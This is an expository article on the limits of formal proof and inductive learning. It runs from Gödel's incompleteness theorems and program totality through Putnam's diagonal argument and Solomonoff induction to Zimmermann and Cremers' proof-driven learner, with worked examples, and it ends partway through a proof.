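# What a formal system can prove and what an inductive learner can learn

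## What do proof, totality and learning in the limit mean?

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. An inductive learner is a procedure that reads a sequence piece by piece and tries to predict how it continues or to name the rule behind it. Logicians have studied the limits of formal systems since Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. Hilary Putnam, E. Mark Gold and Ray Solomonoff began the mathematical study of learners in the 1960s. Solomonoff's universal method of prediction weighs all possible programs at once. Both subjects are limited by the fact that no mechanical test separates the programs that always produce an answer, called total programs, from those that sometimes run forever. A formal system can prove that some programs are total, but it can never do so for all the total ones. How much this gap limits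 a learner depends on what we mean by proof, totality and learning.

### Theories and their theorems

The formal system is a theory, T. A program can decide whether a given statement is an axiom of T and whether a given step follows one of T's rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a program can therefore also decide whether a finite string of formulas is a proof in T.

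The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms govern zero, the step from a number to its successor, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but checking whether a given formula is one of them is routine.

Because proofs are checkable, a program can list the theorems of T. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of each one that is. Every theorem eventually appears. A statement that T does not prove never appears, but no finite part of the list is enough by itself to show this, so the list can't be used as a test for whether a statement is a theorem.

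Theories can be trustworthy to different degrees. A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is 1-consistent if it never proves a false statement of the form "this computation halts". It is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. A sound theory is 1-consistent, and a 1-consistent theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false halting statements.

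### Total programs

A program may halt with an output on some inputs and run for ever on others. It is total if it halts with an output on every input. A program that takes no input and writes out bits is total if it keeps producing bits for ever.

It is easy to decide whether program p halts on input x within t steps: run it for t steps. Deciding whether p halts on x with no limit on the number of steps is the halting problem, and no total program can do it. Kötzing (2012) lists this among the basic facts of the subject in *Limits of Computational Learning*. To see why, suppose some total program H answered correctly in every case. We could then write a program that takes the code of any program q, uses H to find out whether q halts when given its own code, and does the opposite: it loops if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "loops". Given its own code, this program would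 halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist.

Halting is undecidable, but the claim that p halts on x has a simple form, "there is a t such that p halts on x within t steps". Logicians call statements of the form "there is a y such that a checkable fact holds" Σ1. If such a statement is true, a finite run confirms it. The consistency of T is a Π1 statement, which has the form "for all y, a checkable fact holds". Here the fact is that y is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. A finite search can refute a Π1 statement but never confirm it.

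A program p is total if for every input x there is a t such that p halts on x within t steps. Statements of this form are Π2, and no finite run can show that p is total or that it isn't. It may halt on the first million inputs and run forever on the next, or run for a year on one input and then halt. Deciding whether a program is total can also require solving an open mathematical problem. For example, a program that, given n, searches for two primes above n that differ by 2 is total if and only if the twin prime conjecture is true.

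Kötzing proves that totality is strictly harder than halting. It is easy to turn a halting question into a totality question. To find out whether p halts on 0, build a program that ignores its input and runs p on 0, and ask whether the new program is total. No computable procedure can translate in the other direction. Suppose a computable procedure s turned every program e into a program s(e) that halts on 0 exactly if e is total. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows programs to use their own code, so there is a program e that, on input x, runs s(e) on 0 for x steps. If s(e) has not halted by then, e outputs 0; otherwise, e loops forever. This e is total exactly if s(e) never halts on 0, which contradicts the assumption.

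A theory T is 1-consistent if and only if every program that T proves total really is total, and this description of 1-consistency is more useful than the first. It assumes that T contains some basic arithmetic, as every theory does from here on. To prove one direction, suppose that T is 1-consistent and proves p total. Then for each number n, T also proves that p halts on n. This is a halting statement, so it is true, and p is therefore total. For the other direction, suppose that T is not 1-consistent, so it proves that some computation halts when it actually runs forever. Then T also proves total the program that ignores its input and runs this computation, although that program does not halt on any input.

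### What Gödel's theorems state

J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version of the first incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, the language of T contains a sentence such that T proves neither it nor its negation. Gödel's proof uses a description of T to construct a Π1 sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if T does not prove G". If T proved G, T would also prove that a proof of G exists, because that proof could be checked, and so T would prove the negation of G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. Gödel's argument needs 1-consistency to show that T does not prove the negation of G either. Rosser used a different sentence, for which consistency is enough.

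If G is added to T as an axiom, the new theory proves G in one line, though it has an unprovable sentence of its own. The common reading of the theorem, that some truths are beyond all proof, is therefore wrong. The theorem also does not apply to every theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the arithmetic of addition alone and the first-order theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication as examples of complete theories.

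The second theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove the Π1 statement that expresses T's consistency. It needs slightly more arithmetic in T than the first, and PA has plenty. Again the result concerns provability in T and nothing else. It gives no reason to doubt that T is consistent, and it leaves open whether someone can establish this by other means, which for many theories is perfectly possible. It is also sensitive to how one writes the consistency statement down. Rosser's substitute for "provable" picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary notion if T is consistent, and yet T does prove the "consistency" statement built from it. (Löb's theorem, which sharpens the second theorem, becomes important only for agents that reason about their own reasoning.)

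The second theorem also shows why consistency is a weak guarantee. If PA is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "PA is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom gives another consistent theory. But the new theory proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, which is false, so it is not 1-consistent. It also proves that a program that runs this search on every input is total, although the program never halts. A learner that relied on such proofs could get stuck running a program forever.

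### The total programs that T misses

Now suppose that T is 1-consistent. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the programs on numbers that T proves total, in the order in which they appear in a list of T's theorems. The function d is defined so that d(n) is 1 if pₙ(n) is 0, and 0 otherwise. We can compute d(n) by listing theorems until pₙ appears and then running pₙ on n. The run always ends, because T is 1-consistent and pₙ is therefore total, so d is total too. But d differs from every pₙ at the input n, so T does not prove the totality of any program that computes d.

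The argument is a computable form of Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it works on any computable list of total functions. The Open Logic Project's *Non-Primitive Recursive Functions* uses it, with "add one" in place of the switch, to show that some computable functions are not primitive recursive. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a survey of the learning theory of computable functions, uses it to show that no computable list of total functions contains every total computable function. So no program can list exactly the total programs, although a program can list the provably total ones.

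The proof that d is total assumed that T is 1-consistent. T cannot prove its own 1-consistency, since it would then prove its own consistency. A stronger theory that takes this assumption as an axiom does prove d total, but for the same reason there is another total computable function that it cannot prove total. Some such functions are less contrived than d. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, mention the Goodstein function, a total computable function from number theory that PA cannot prove total.

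A function counts as provably total in T if T proves that at least one program for it is total. T may be unable to prove this of other programs for the same function. For example, let z be a program that, on input x, checks whether any number below x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If it finds one, it loops forever; otherwise it outputs 0. T proves that z's totality is equivalent to T's own consistency, so if T is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that T does not prove z total. But in that case z outputs 0 on every input, and so does a one-line program that T easily proves total. The function that z computes is therefore provably total in T, unlike d, which has no program that T proves total.

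### Three kinds of success on a sequence

Learning theorists often begin with sequences that look constant and may then change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) takes its example from Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, in which either all examined emeralds are green, or they are green up to some critical time and blue from then on. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, the learner faces either an endless run of zeros or some number k of zeros followed by ones forever. It does not know which sequence it faces, or what k is if there is a change.

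If the learner only has to guess the next bit, it succeeds when all its guesses are right from some point on. A program that guesses 0 until it sees a 1, and 1 from then on, makes at most one mistake on any sequence in this family. In general, a successful learner may make any finite number of mistakes, and there is no limit on how late the last one can come.

A more ambitious learner proposes a program for the whole sequence and may replace it as more data come in. Gold introduced this model in 1967 and called it identification in the limit. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many changes, it settles permanently on one correct program. In the example, it starts with "zeros for ever". If a 1 appears after k zeros, it switches to "k zeros, then ones" and keeps that program.

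A learner that has settled on a correct program can predict by running it. Before then, running its current program is risky, because a wrong program may loop forever on the input that the prediction needs. Kötzing uses what he calls self-describing functions to show that requiring a predictor to be total, meaning that it answers whatever the data, limits what it can learn. Written as a sequence of numbers, such a function begins with the code of a program that generates the whole sequence. A learner can therefore identify it from the first term and never change its mind. A predictor can run the same program and so succeed on every self-describing sequence, but it may never answer on other data whose first term codes a program that loops. A total predictor always answers, but every total predictor fails on some self-describing sequence.

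A learner may output probabilities instead of guesses. In the definition that Zimmermann and Cremers adopt, the learner gives a probability for the next bit, and multiplying these probabilities along a continuation gives one for the next k bits. It learns a sequence if, for every ε > 0, there is a point after which it always assigns the true next k bits a probability above 1 − ε, for every k at once. This is stricter than requiring the probability of the true next bit to tend to 1. Suppose the sequence is all zeros, and that after n zeros a learner gives the next zero probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). This tends to 1, but the learner does not learn the sequence, because its probability that the next k bits are all zeros is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. A learner that uses 1 − 1/(n + 2)² does learn it, because the corresponding product stays above (n + 1)/(n + 2) however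 large k is.

For a total learner on a fixed sequence of bits, the same things are learnable whether the learner outputs guesses or probabilities. A learner whose probabilities converge in this sense can guess the likelier bit each time, and its guesses will be right from some point on. Conversely, a learner whose guesses are right from some point on can assign probability 1 − 1/(n + 2)² to the guess it makes after n bits, and these probabilities will converge.

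Under all these definitions, a learner can succeed without any signal that it has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to make this point. In the emerald example, no such signal can be reliable. Suppose a learner announces, after reading some number of zeros, that its current program, "zeros for ever", is final. It would make the same announcement on a sequence that begins with those zeros and continues with ones, where the announcement would be false. We can therefore be certain that the method will settle on the right answer without ever being certain that its present answer is right.

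Finite learning is a stricter model in which the learner can wait any length of time but then gives a single answer that it may not revise. *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions* (Balbach, 2026), a computer-checked development of the theory, includes the result that finite learning is strictly weaker than learning in the limit. The emerald family, for example, can be learned in the limit but not finitely.

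### Proofs in the learner and proofs about the learner

"Does what T can prove limit what a learner can learn?" has two readings, and people often run them together.

On one reading, the learner uses the proofs. It lists the theorems of T, and the totality proofs it finds determine which programs it may run, or for how long. What T cannot prove then limits what the learner can learn. If it may adopt only programs that T proves total, it will never adopt a program for d, however many bits of d it has read. A stronger theory might help it, and a theory that is not 1-consistent could make it fail.

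On the other reading, the proofs are about the learner. We fix a learner, which need not contain a theorem-prover, and ask whether T proves that it is total or that it succeeds on a given sequence. If T cannot prove one of these properties, we cannot verify it in T, but the learner may still have it. For example, the program z becomes a learner if its input x is the number of bits read so far and its output is its guess for the next bit. If T is consistent, z always answers and is never wrong on the sequence of zeros, but T cannot prove even that z always answers.

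## Why can no computable predictor learn every computable sequence?

Computability limits a learner even when no theory T is involved. A sequence of bits is computable if some total program writes it out. For every computable sequence there is a predictor that never makes a mistake on it, since it can run that program and ignore the data. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no single total program eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence.

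### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a fixed definition of how strongly a body of evidence confirms a prediction. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* sets out the two conditions Putnam placed on any such definition. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability the definition gives to the next observation that fits the pattern must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The definition must also be computable, or at least satisfy a somewhat weaker condition of the same kind. Putnam proved that no definition can meet both conditions.

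Let P be any total program that reads a finite string of bits and outputs a probability that the next bit is 1. We use P to build a sequence one bit at a time. First, we run P on the empty string. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, the first bit is 0; otherwise, it is 1. We then run P on that bit, choose the second bit in the same way, and continue. Every step ends because P is total, so the sequence is computable. But P never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. If P outputs guesses instead of probabilities, all of its guesses are wrong.

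For example, take the predictor that guesses whichever bit has appeared more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence that defeats it begins with the following four bits.

| Bits so far | More frequent bit | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates forever, and the majority predictor is wrong every time. Another simple predictor, which guesses 0 first and then the opposite of the previous bit, makes only one mistake on this sequence. The same construction applied to that second predictor gives 1111…, on which it is wrong every time and the majority predictor makes only one mistake.

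The proof has a small gap if a program can only approximate P's probabilities, because the program may then be unable to determine whether a probability is above 1/2 or exactly 1/2. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, point out that estimates are enough. Suppose we estimate the probability of a 1 with an error of less than 1/8, and make the next bit 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. P then always gives the actual bit a probability below 5/8, so these probabilities still don't converge to 1. A program only slightly longer than P can generate this sequence, and Legg's results on the complexity of predictors start from that fact.

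Allowing the predictor to be partial does not help if it must still answer at every step on every computable sequence. Every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence, such as the one that continues with zeros. The predictor must therefore answer on every finite string, which makes it total.

### Learning by enumeration

Putnam thought the fault lay in Carnap's kind of definition, and he described a method he believed would escape the argument. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method predicts with the earliest proposed hypothesis that the data have not refuted. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually adopts it and never gives it up. The mechanical version of this method is learning by enumeration.

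Suppose a program lists total programs q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, each of which writes an infinite sequence of bits. After reading n bits, the learner compares them with the first n bits that q₀ writes. If they differ, it tries q₁, and so on until it finds a match. It then guesses the matching program's next bit. If the data come from qₖ, every wrong guess rules out another program before qₖ in the list, so the learner makes at most k mistakes.

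This search would never end on data that no listed program fits. Zeugmann and Zilles avoid the problem by alternating the list with a second one that has a program for every finite string followed by zeros. Some program then always fits the data, so the learner is total.

The number of mistakes can be much smaller than k. Zeugmann and Zilles present a method by Barzdin and Freivalds in which the learner takes a block of programs and guesses the bit that most of the unrefuted ones predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half the programs left in the block. When a block is empty, the learner moves on to the next, and the blocks grow so fast that the total number of mistakes is at most about 4 log₂ k. If the right program is the millionth in the list, the bound falls from a million mistakes to about 80.

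Both methods need a list that contains only total programs. Suppose that q₃ writes 1011 and then runs for ever without writing a fifth bit. If the data begin with 1011 and have refuted q₀, q₁ and q₂, the learner runs q₃ to get the next bit and waits for ever. It can't skip the programs that get stuck, because it has no general way to recognise them. It could set a time limit and move on when a program exceeds it. But the right program might also be slow, and if it exceeds the limit repeatedly, the learner may keep dropping it and never settle.

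No computable list of total programs covers every total computable function, so Putnam's argument also applies to his own method. If we fix a computable list of total programs, the method becomes a computable predictor, and the diagonal construction produces a computable sequence that it fails to learn. If we leave the list for future scientists to supply, we have not yet specified a predictor. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's method and Carnap's probabilities are in exactly the same position, and that Putnam found a difference only because he compared a general scheme with particular methods.

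### Exactly which sets of sequences are learnable

A total next-bit predictor can learn a set of sequences if and only if some uniformly computable family contains that set. A family is uniformly computable if its sequences can be listed so that one total program computes bit x of the n-th sequence from n and x. The "if" direction holds because learning by enumeration works for any such family. Zeugmann and Zilles credit this equivalence to Barzdin.

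The enumeration method proves one direction. For the other, let P be a total predictor that guesses the next bit. For each finite string s, form an infinite sequence by starting with s, then repeatedly running P on the string so far and appending its guess. One total program can compute any bit of any of these sequences, because it only has to run P a finite number of times. A program can also list the finite strings, so the sequences form a uniformly computable family. Suppose that P learns some sequence and makes no mistakes after the first n bits. If s consists of those n bits, P's guesses continue s exactly as the sequence does, so the sequence is in the family.

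The majority predictor, for example, learns exactly the sequences that are constant from some point on. Continuing any string with its guesses produces such a sequence, and on any such sequence the constant bit eventually becomes the majority.

Zeugmann and Zilles note that the primitive recursive functions also form a uniformly computable family. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, and they include most functions that come up in ordinary mathematics. A single computable predictor can therefore learn every primitive recursive sequence.

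As an example of a pattern that a good method should detect, Putnam gave a sequence with one colour at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and that he wanted to cover only "laws of finite span", in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Deterministic laws of this kind produce sequences that eventually repeat, and the eventually repeating sequences form a uniformly computable family. Carnap's restriction therefore makes a computable method possible, but the method need not detect the pattern of the primes, which is easy to compute. Any other restriction that makes learning possible will also leave out some computable sequence.

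Given a predictor P and a computable sequence that defeats it, we can add this sequence to the family we built from P and apply learning by enumeration. The new predictor learns this sequence and everything P learns, but another computable sequence defeats it. Similarly, adding Gödel's sentence G to a consistent theory T gives a theory that proves G but not its own Gödel sentence.

Running time gives an equivalent characterisation. The generator time function of a program gives the number of steps the program needs to write its first n bits. Barzdin and Freivalds showed that a set of sequences is learnable in this sense exactly when there is a single total computable function t such that every sequence in the set has a program whose generator time function is dominated by t. Zeugmann and Zilles prove the theorem for functions in general.

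A uniformly computable family gives a time bound t, where t(n) is the longest time that any of the programs for sequences 0 to n needs to write n bits. For the i-th sequence, this bound is sufficient from n = i on. Conversely, a time bound t gives a family with one sequence for each pair of a program q and a number k. Program q gets t(n) + k steps to write its first n bits, and if it runs out of time, the rest of the sequence is filled with zeros. One total program computes all these sequences. If t dominates the generator time function of q, a large enough k covers the finitely many places where t alone is too small, so the family contains the sequence that q writes. The time limit solves the problem of the stuck program q₃, because the learner stops waiting when the limit is reached.

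### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's method, published in 1964, uses all the programs at once. In its simplest form, every program that writes an infinite sequence gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Shorter programs usually get larger weights. Let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x. After reading x, the method predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x).

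Suppose there are only three programs: "zeros for ever" with weight 1/2, "ones for ever" with weight 1/4, and "alternate, starting with 1" with weight 1/8. If the first bit is 1, the first program is ruled out and M(1) is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Only the second program predicts another 1, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 2/3. If the next bit is 0 instead, only the alternating program remains, and the method predicts the rest of its sequence with probability 1.

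With all total programs in the mixture, the method learns every computable sequence. If a program of weight w writes the true sequence, it always agrees with the data, so M never falls below w. Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability of at most 1/2, M falls by at least half. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this can happen at most 100 times. The method also satisfies the stricter definition of learning from the previous section. Along the true sequence, M decreases towards a limit of at least w, so it eventually gets so close to this limit that it can hardly fall further, however many bits follow. The probability that the method gives to the whole true continuation is then close to 1.

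The method can also handle random data, such as tosses of a biased coin, if the mixture contains computable probability distributions over sequences instead of single sequences. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that Solomonoff's mixture converges in the strong sense, for entire continuations, whenever a computable distribution generates the data. According to Legg and colleagues, if the true distribution has weight w, the expected sum of squared distances between the predicted and true probabilities is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, for a suitable measure of distance.

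Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, distinguishes two reasons for calling such a mixture universal. The first is that it is reliable, because it converges to the truth whenever the source of the data is computable. The second applies even if nature is not computable, because it compares the mixture with other predictors. If we score a predictor by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual bits, the mixture's score on any sequence is worse than that of a given computable predictor by at most a constant. The mixture therefore does about as well as any method we could use, but we can't use the mixture itself because it is not computable.

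*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the Solomonoff mixture M is not computable, by Putnam's argument. If M were computable, it would fail on some computable sequence, but it succeeds on all of them. To calculate M(x), we would have to leave out the programs that are not total, meaning those that eventually get stuck, and we can't tell which ones these are.

Solomonoff's other proposals, which Leonid Levin made mathematically precise, include the programs that get stuck. A program that writes 1011 and then hangs contributes its weight to M(1011) but not to M(10110) or M(10111). M(x0) and M(x1) may then add up to less than M(x), and mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Including stuck programs lets us approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with x. According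 to *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003), the universal semimeasure is attractive mainly because programs can approximate it from below and because, up to a constant factor, it is at least as large as every other semimeasure with this property. The diagonal argument does not apply to this class, which contains its own universal element.

Sterkenburg's criticism is that a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Both numbers rise as the calculation goes on, so the ratio can go up or down. Suppose we could approximate the predicted probability of a 1 from below. We could then write ones until we find that the predicted probability of another 1 is above 1/2, which must happen because the method learns the sequence of all ones. We then write a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method gives a probability above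 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often. This contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence, so the approximation from below can't exist.

This leaves a calculation that converges to the right probability but gives no way to tell how close it is. Anyone who wants to predict must stop the calculation. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's original argument defeats it. Otherwise, the method is no more usable than before. Sterkenburg adds that moving to still weaker notions of computability doesn't help, because the same two diagonal arguments apply at each level.

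Defenders can still treat the mixture as an ideal that practical methods approximate, and Solomonoff called it a "gold standard". Its proven error bounds hold even though it is incomputable, but they don't carry over to the approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* points to a tension between two common defences. One is that the weights' dependence on an arbitrary choice of programming language does not matter, because the predictions converge anyway. The other responds to incomputability by proposing a computable approximation. But a computable approximation fails to converge on some computable sequences, so someone who uses the second defence can no longer rely on the first.

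### How much outside help would be enough?

We can measure how far a computable learner falls short by giving it an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some fixed kind, even if no program could. An oracle for the halting problem is enough to let it learn every computable sequence. In *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues describe Gold's procedure, in which the learner names the first program that halts with the right value on all the data so far. The oracle tells the learner which programs halt, so it never waits for one that doesn't.

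Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum proved in 1991 that an oracle allows a learner to identify every total computable function in the limit exactly when the oracle is "high". Some high oracles are strictly weaker than the halting oracle. Barmpalias and Stephan (2018), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, explain that a high oracle makes it possible to decide in the limit whether a program is total, meaning that the answer may change finitely many times but is eventually right. They also use Martin's theorem that an oracle is high exactly when it can compute a function that dominates every total computable function.

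Such a function f is enough. The learner again goes through all pairs of a program q and a number k, and gives q at most f(n) + k steps to write its first n bits. It rejects a pair if q exceeds the limit or contradicts the data. A correct program is total, so its generator time function is computable and f dominates it. Some k covers the exceptions, so the program survives in at least one pair. Any pair that survives forever contains a correct program, since q keeps writing bits and they always match. The learner names the program in the first surviving pair, so it eventually settles on a correct program.

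The learner needs a high oracle only because it must settle on one program. Fortnow and colleagues show that some "low" oracles are enough if the learner may keep switching between correct programs forever. An oracle is low if the halting problem for programs that can consult it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem.

A learner that only has to guess the next bit can also manage with a weaker oracle, which can come from logic. Let C be a complete and consistent extension of PA, which contains every sentence or its negation but never both. For each program q, C defines an infinite sequence whose n-th bit is 1 if C contains the sentence "the n-th bit that q writes is 1" and 0 otherwise. If q writes an n-th bit, PA proves which bit it is, so the sequence has the same bit in that place. If q gets stuck first, the sequence still has a bit there. The resulting list of sequences includes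 every computable one, and learning by enumeration works on it. No program can compute C, by Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem, but Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare showed that some such extensions are low.

Without an oracle, a learner can list every program that might be right, but it must use a computable limit on how long it waits, and any such limit is too short for some programs. If f is a total computable function, so is f(n) + 1, which f does not dominate. The learner therefore needs a source of ever larger limits that are known to be total. In the generator-predictor theorem of Zimmermann and Cremers, it gets them from the totality proofs of a theory T.

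## How can totality proofs be turned into a learner?

A learner that gives every program a time limit never gets stuck, but if it fixes one computable limit in advance, it fails on sequences whose programs are all too slow. Zimmermann and Cremers let the limit grow instead. At each step, their learner reads one bit of data and derives one theorem of T. Once it derives a theorem that a function is total, it can safely compute the function's values and use them as time limits. Their generator-predictor theorem, which they presented at the Turing Centenary Conference in 2012, states that this learner succeeds on every sequence that some program writes within a time limit that T proves total.

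### Which theories can drive the learner

The construction does not depend on a particular logic. It needs five things, which Zimmermann and Cremers together call a logic frame. The first two are a collection of structures, such as the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, and a collection of sentences. A satisfaction relation determines which sentences are true in which structures, and a deduction system derives sentences from other sentences. The fifth is a set of core axioms that the learner refers to. For PA, the sentences and the deduction system come from ordinary first-order logic, and the core axioms are the axioms of PA.

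A logic frame is admissible if it meets three conditions. First, a program can list its core axioms and everything that follows from them. Second, its deduction system is sound, which here means that it derives only sentences that are true in every structure where the axioms are true. Third, each program f has a sentence that serves as the claim "f is total", and if the core axioms prove this sentence, f is total.

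Soundness of the deduction system does not guarantee the condition on totality sentences, because a sound system can still be applied to axioms that are false of the natural numbers. For theories of arithmetic with the usual totality sentences, the condition is 1-consistency. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" uses the same sound deduction system as PA, but it is not admissible because it is not 1-consistent.

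The condition applies only to totality sentences that the frame proves. Suppose we use the sentence 0 = 1 to stand for "f is total" for every f. Consistent axioms never prove 0 = 1, so the frame is admissible but useless for learning. From here on, T is an admissible theory with ordinary totality sentences.

### The guard function

Let Gₚ be the generator time function of a program p. If p stops writing, Gₚ(n) is infinite from the first missing bit on. The program q₃ from the previous section writes 1011 and then gets stuck, so its generator time is finite up to n = 4 and infinite from n = 5. Zimmermann and Cremers count steps on one fixed universal machine, since another choice would change running times by at most a logarithmic factor.

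The learner's time limit at step n is the value g(n) of the guard function. To compute g(n), we list the first n theorems of T and pick out those stating that some function is total. We then compute each of these functions at n and take the largest value, or 0 if there are none. This involves finitely many computations, and each one ends because T is admissible, so g is a total computable function.

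Suppose the totality of f is the m-th theorem in the list. From n = m on, f is one of the functions the learner compares, so g(n) is at least f(n), which means that g dominates f. The same holds for every function that T proves total, so g eventually allows at least as much time as each of them. How soon it does so for a particular f depends on when the proof of f's totality appears.

### One step of the learner

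Zimmermann and Cremers call the learner Λ(T). Its hypotheses are all the programs for the universal machine, written as strings of bits. No program is the beginning of another, and this guarantees that the numbers 2^−length, added up over all programs, come to at most 1. After reading the n-th bit of data, the learner does the following:

1. It derives the n-th theorem of T and computes g(n).
2. It runs every program of length at most n that it has not already discarded, until the program has written n bits or used up g(n) steps.
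3. It labels a program "candidate" if the program wrote n bits in time and they match the data. If the bits do not match, it labels the program "discarded" and never runs it again. If the program ran out of time, it labels it "suspended".
4. It gives each candidate the weight 2^−(length + switches), where "switches" is the number of times the program has gone from suspended back to candidate. All other programs get weight 0.
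5. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the total share of the candidates that write 1 next. If there are no candidates, the probability is 1/2.

The published version compares only the newest bit with the data. Comparing all n bits makes the proof easier to follow and doesn't affect the theorem.

A candidate that has written n bits may never write the next one, so the prediction needs a time limit too. The learner gives the candidate g(n + 1) steps to write n + 1 bits and counts the prediction as 0 if it doesn't finish. Every step therefore ends, and Λ(T) is total. Since the learner considers only finitely many programs at a time, it can also calculate the probabilities exactly, as fractions.

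The learner suspends a program that runs out of time instead of discarding it, because the program may be the right one and T may not yet have proved enough functions total. At every step, the learner tries each suspended program again with the limit g allows at that step. q₃ stays suspended forever, because every value of g is finite.

The penalty for switches deals with programs whose running time rises above the guard function and falls below it again infinitely often. Zimmermann and Cremers call this the hard case in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective*, the slides of their conference talk. Such a program may write exactly the right sequence and still spoil the predictions, because whenever it runs out of time on the next bit, the learner counts its prediction as 0, and the true bit may be 1. If the program came back with its full weight every time, it could pull the learner's probabilities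 away from the truth forever. Halving the weight at each return makes this effect die out. Solomonoff's method can fix a program's initial weight at 2^−length, whereas Λ(T) lowers it retroactively each time the program returns.

### An example with two programs

Suppose the first theorem of T is that the function n is total, the third is that n² is total, and the sixth is that 2ⁿ is total. None of the other theorems among the first eight is a totality theorem. Then g(3) is 9, g(5) is 25 and g(6) is 64.

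Now suppose there are only two programs. Program p writes the true sequence. It has length 5 and needs n² + 5 steps to write n bits. Program q has length 3 and needs only 2n steps, but it gets the eighth bit wrong.

| Bits read (n) | Limit g(n) | Steps q needs | Label of q | Steps p needs | Label of p | Share of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | candidate | – | not yet considered | 0 |
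| 4 | 16 | 8 | candidate | – | not yet considered | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | candidate | 30 | suspended | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | 12 | candidate | 41 | candidate | 1/9 |
| 7 | 128 | 14 | candidate | 54 | candidate | 1/9 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | discarded | 69 | candidate | 1 |

After one or two bits, both programs are too long for the learner to consider, so it gives each possible next bit probability 1/2. From the third bit on, q is a candidate with weight 2⁻³ = 1/8. The learner first runs p after five bits, when p needs 30 steps and the limit is 25, so it suspends p. After six bits, T has proved that 2ⁿ is total, and the limit rises to 64. Now p becomes a candidate, but it has switched once, so its weight is 2^−(5 + 1) = 1/64. Its share of the total weight is (1/64) / (1/8 + 1/64) = 1/9.

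Both programs predict the seventh bit correctly. They disagree about the eighth, and the learner gives the true bit a probability of 1/9. It then discards q, leaving p with the whole share.

If the proof for 2ⁿ had come one theorem earlier, g(5) would have been 32 and the learner would never have suspended p. The weight of p would have been 1/32, and its share after six bits would have been 1/5. The order in which a program lists the theorems of T therefore affects the predictions, although it doesn't change what T proves.

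### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that some program p writes an infinite sequence of bits s, and that an admissible theory T proves the totality of some function f that dominates p's generator time function, so that f(n) is at least Gₚ(n) from some n on. By the generator-predictor theorem, Λ(T) then learns s. The theorem leaves open whether this condition is also necessary for learning.

The proof compares the weight of the programs that predict s correctly with the weight of all the others. After some step N, T has proved f total, f(n) is at least Gₚ(n), and n is at least the length of p, so p always has enough time. Its bits always match the data, so the learner never discards it. From then on, p stays a candidate and never switches again, so its weight stays at some positive number c. In the example, c is 1/64 and p reaches this weight at n = 6.

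Other programs may join p in predicting correctly for good, namely all those that write s and that the learner suspends only finitely often. Every remaining program has a weight that tends to 0:

- If it writes a wrong bit or gets stuck, it can't be a candidate after that point, because a candidate must match all the data.
- If it writes s but the learner suspends it infinitely often, it either stays suspended from some point on or returns infinitely often, with half the weight each time.

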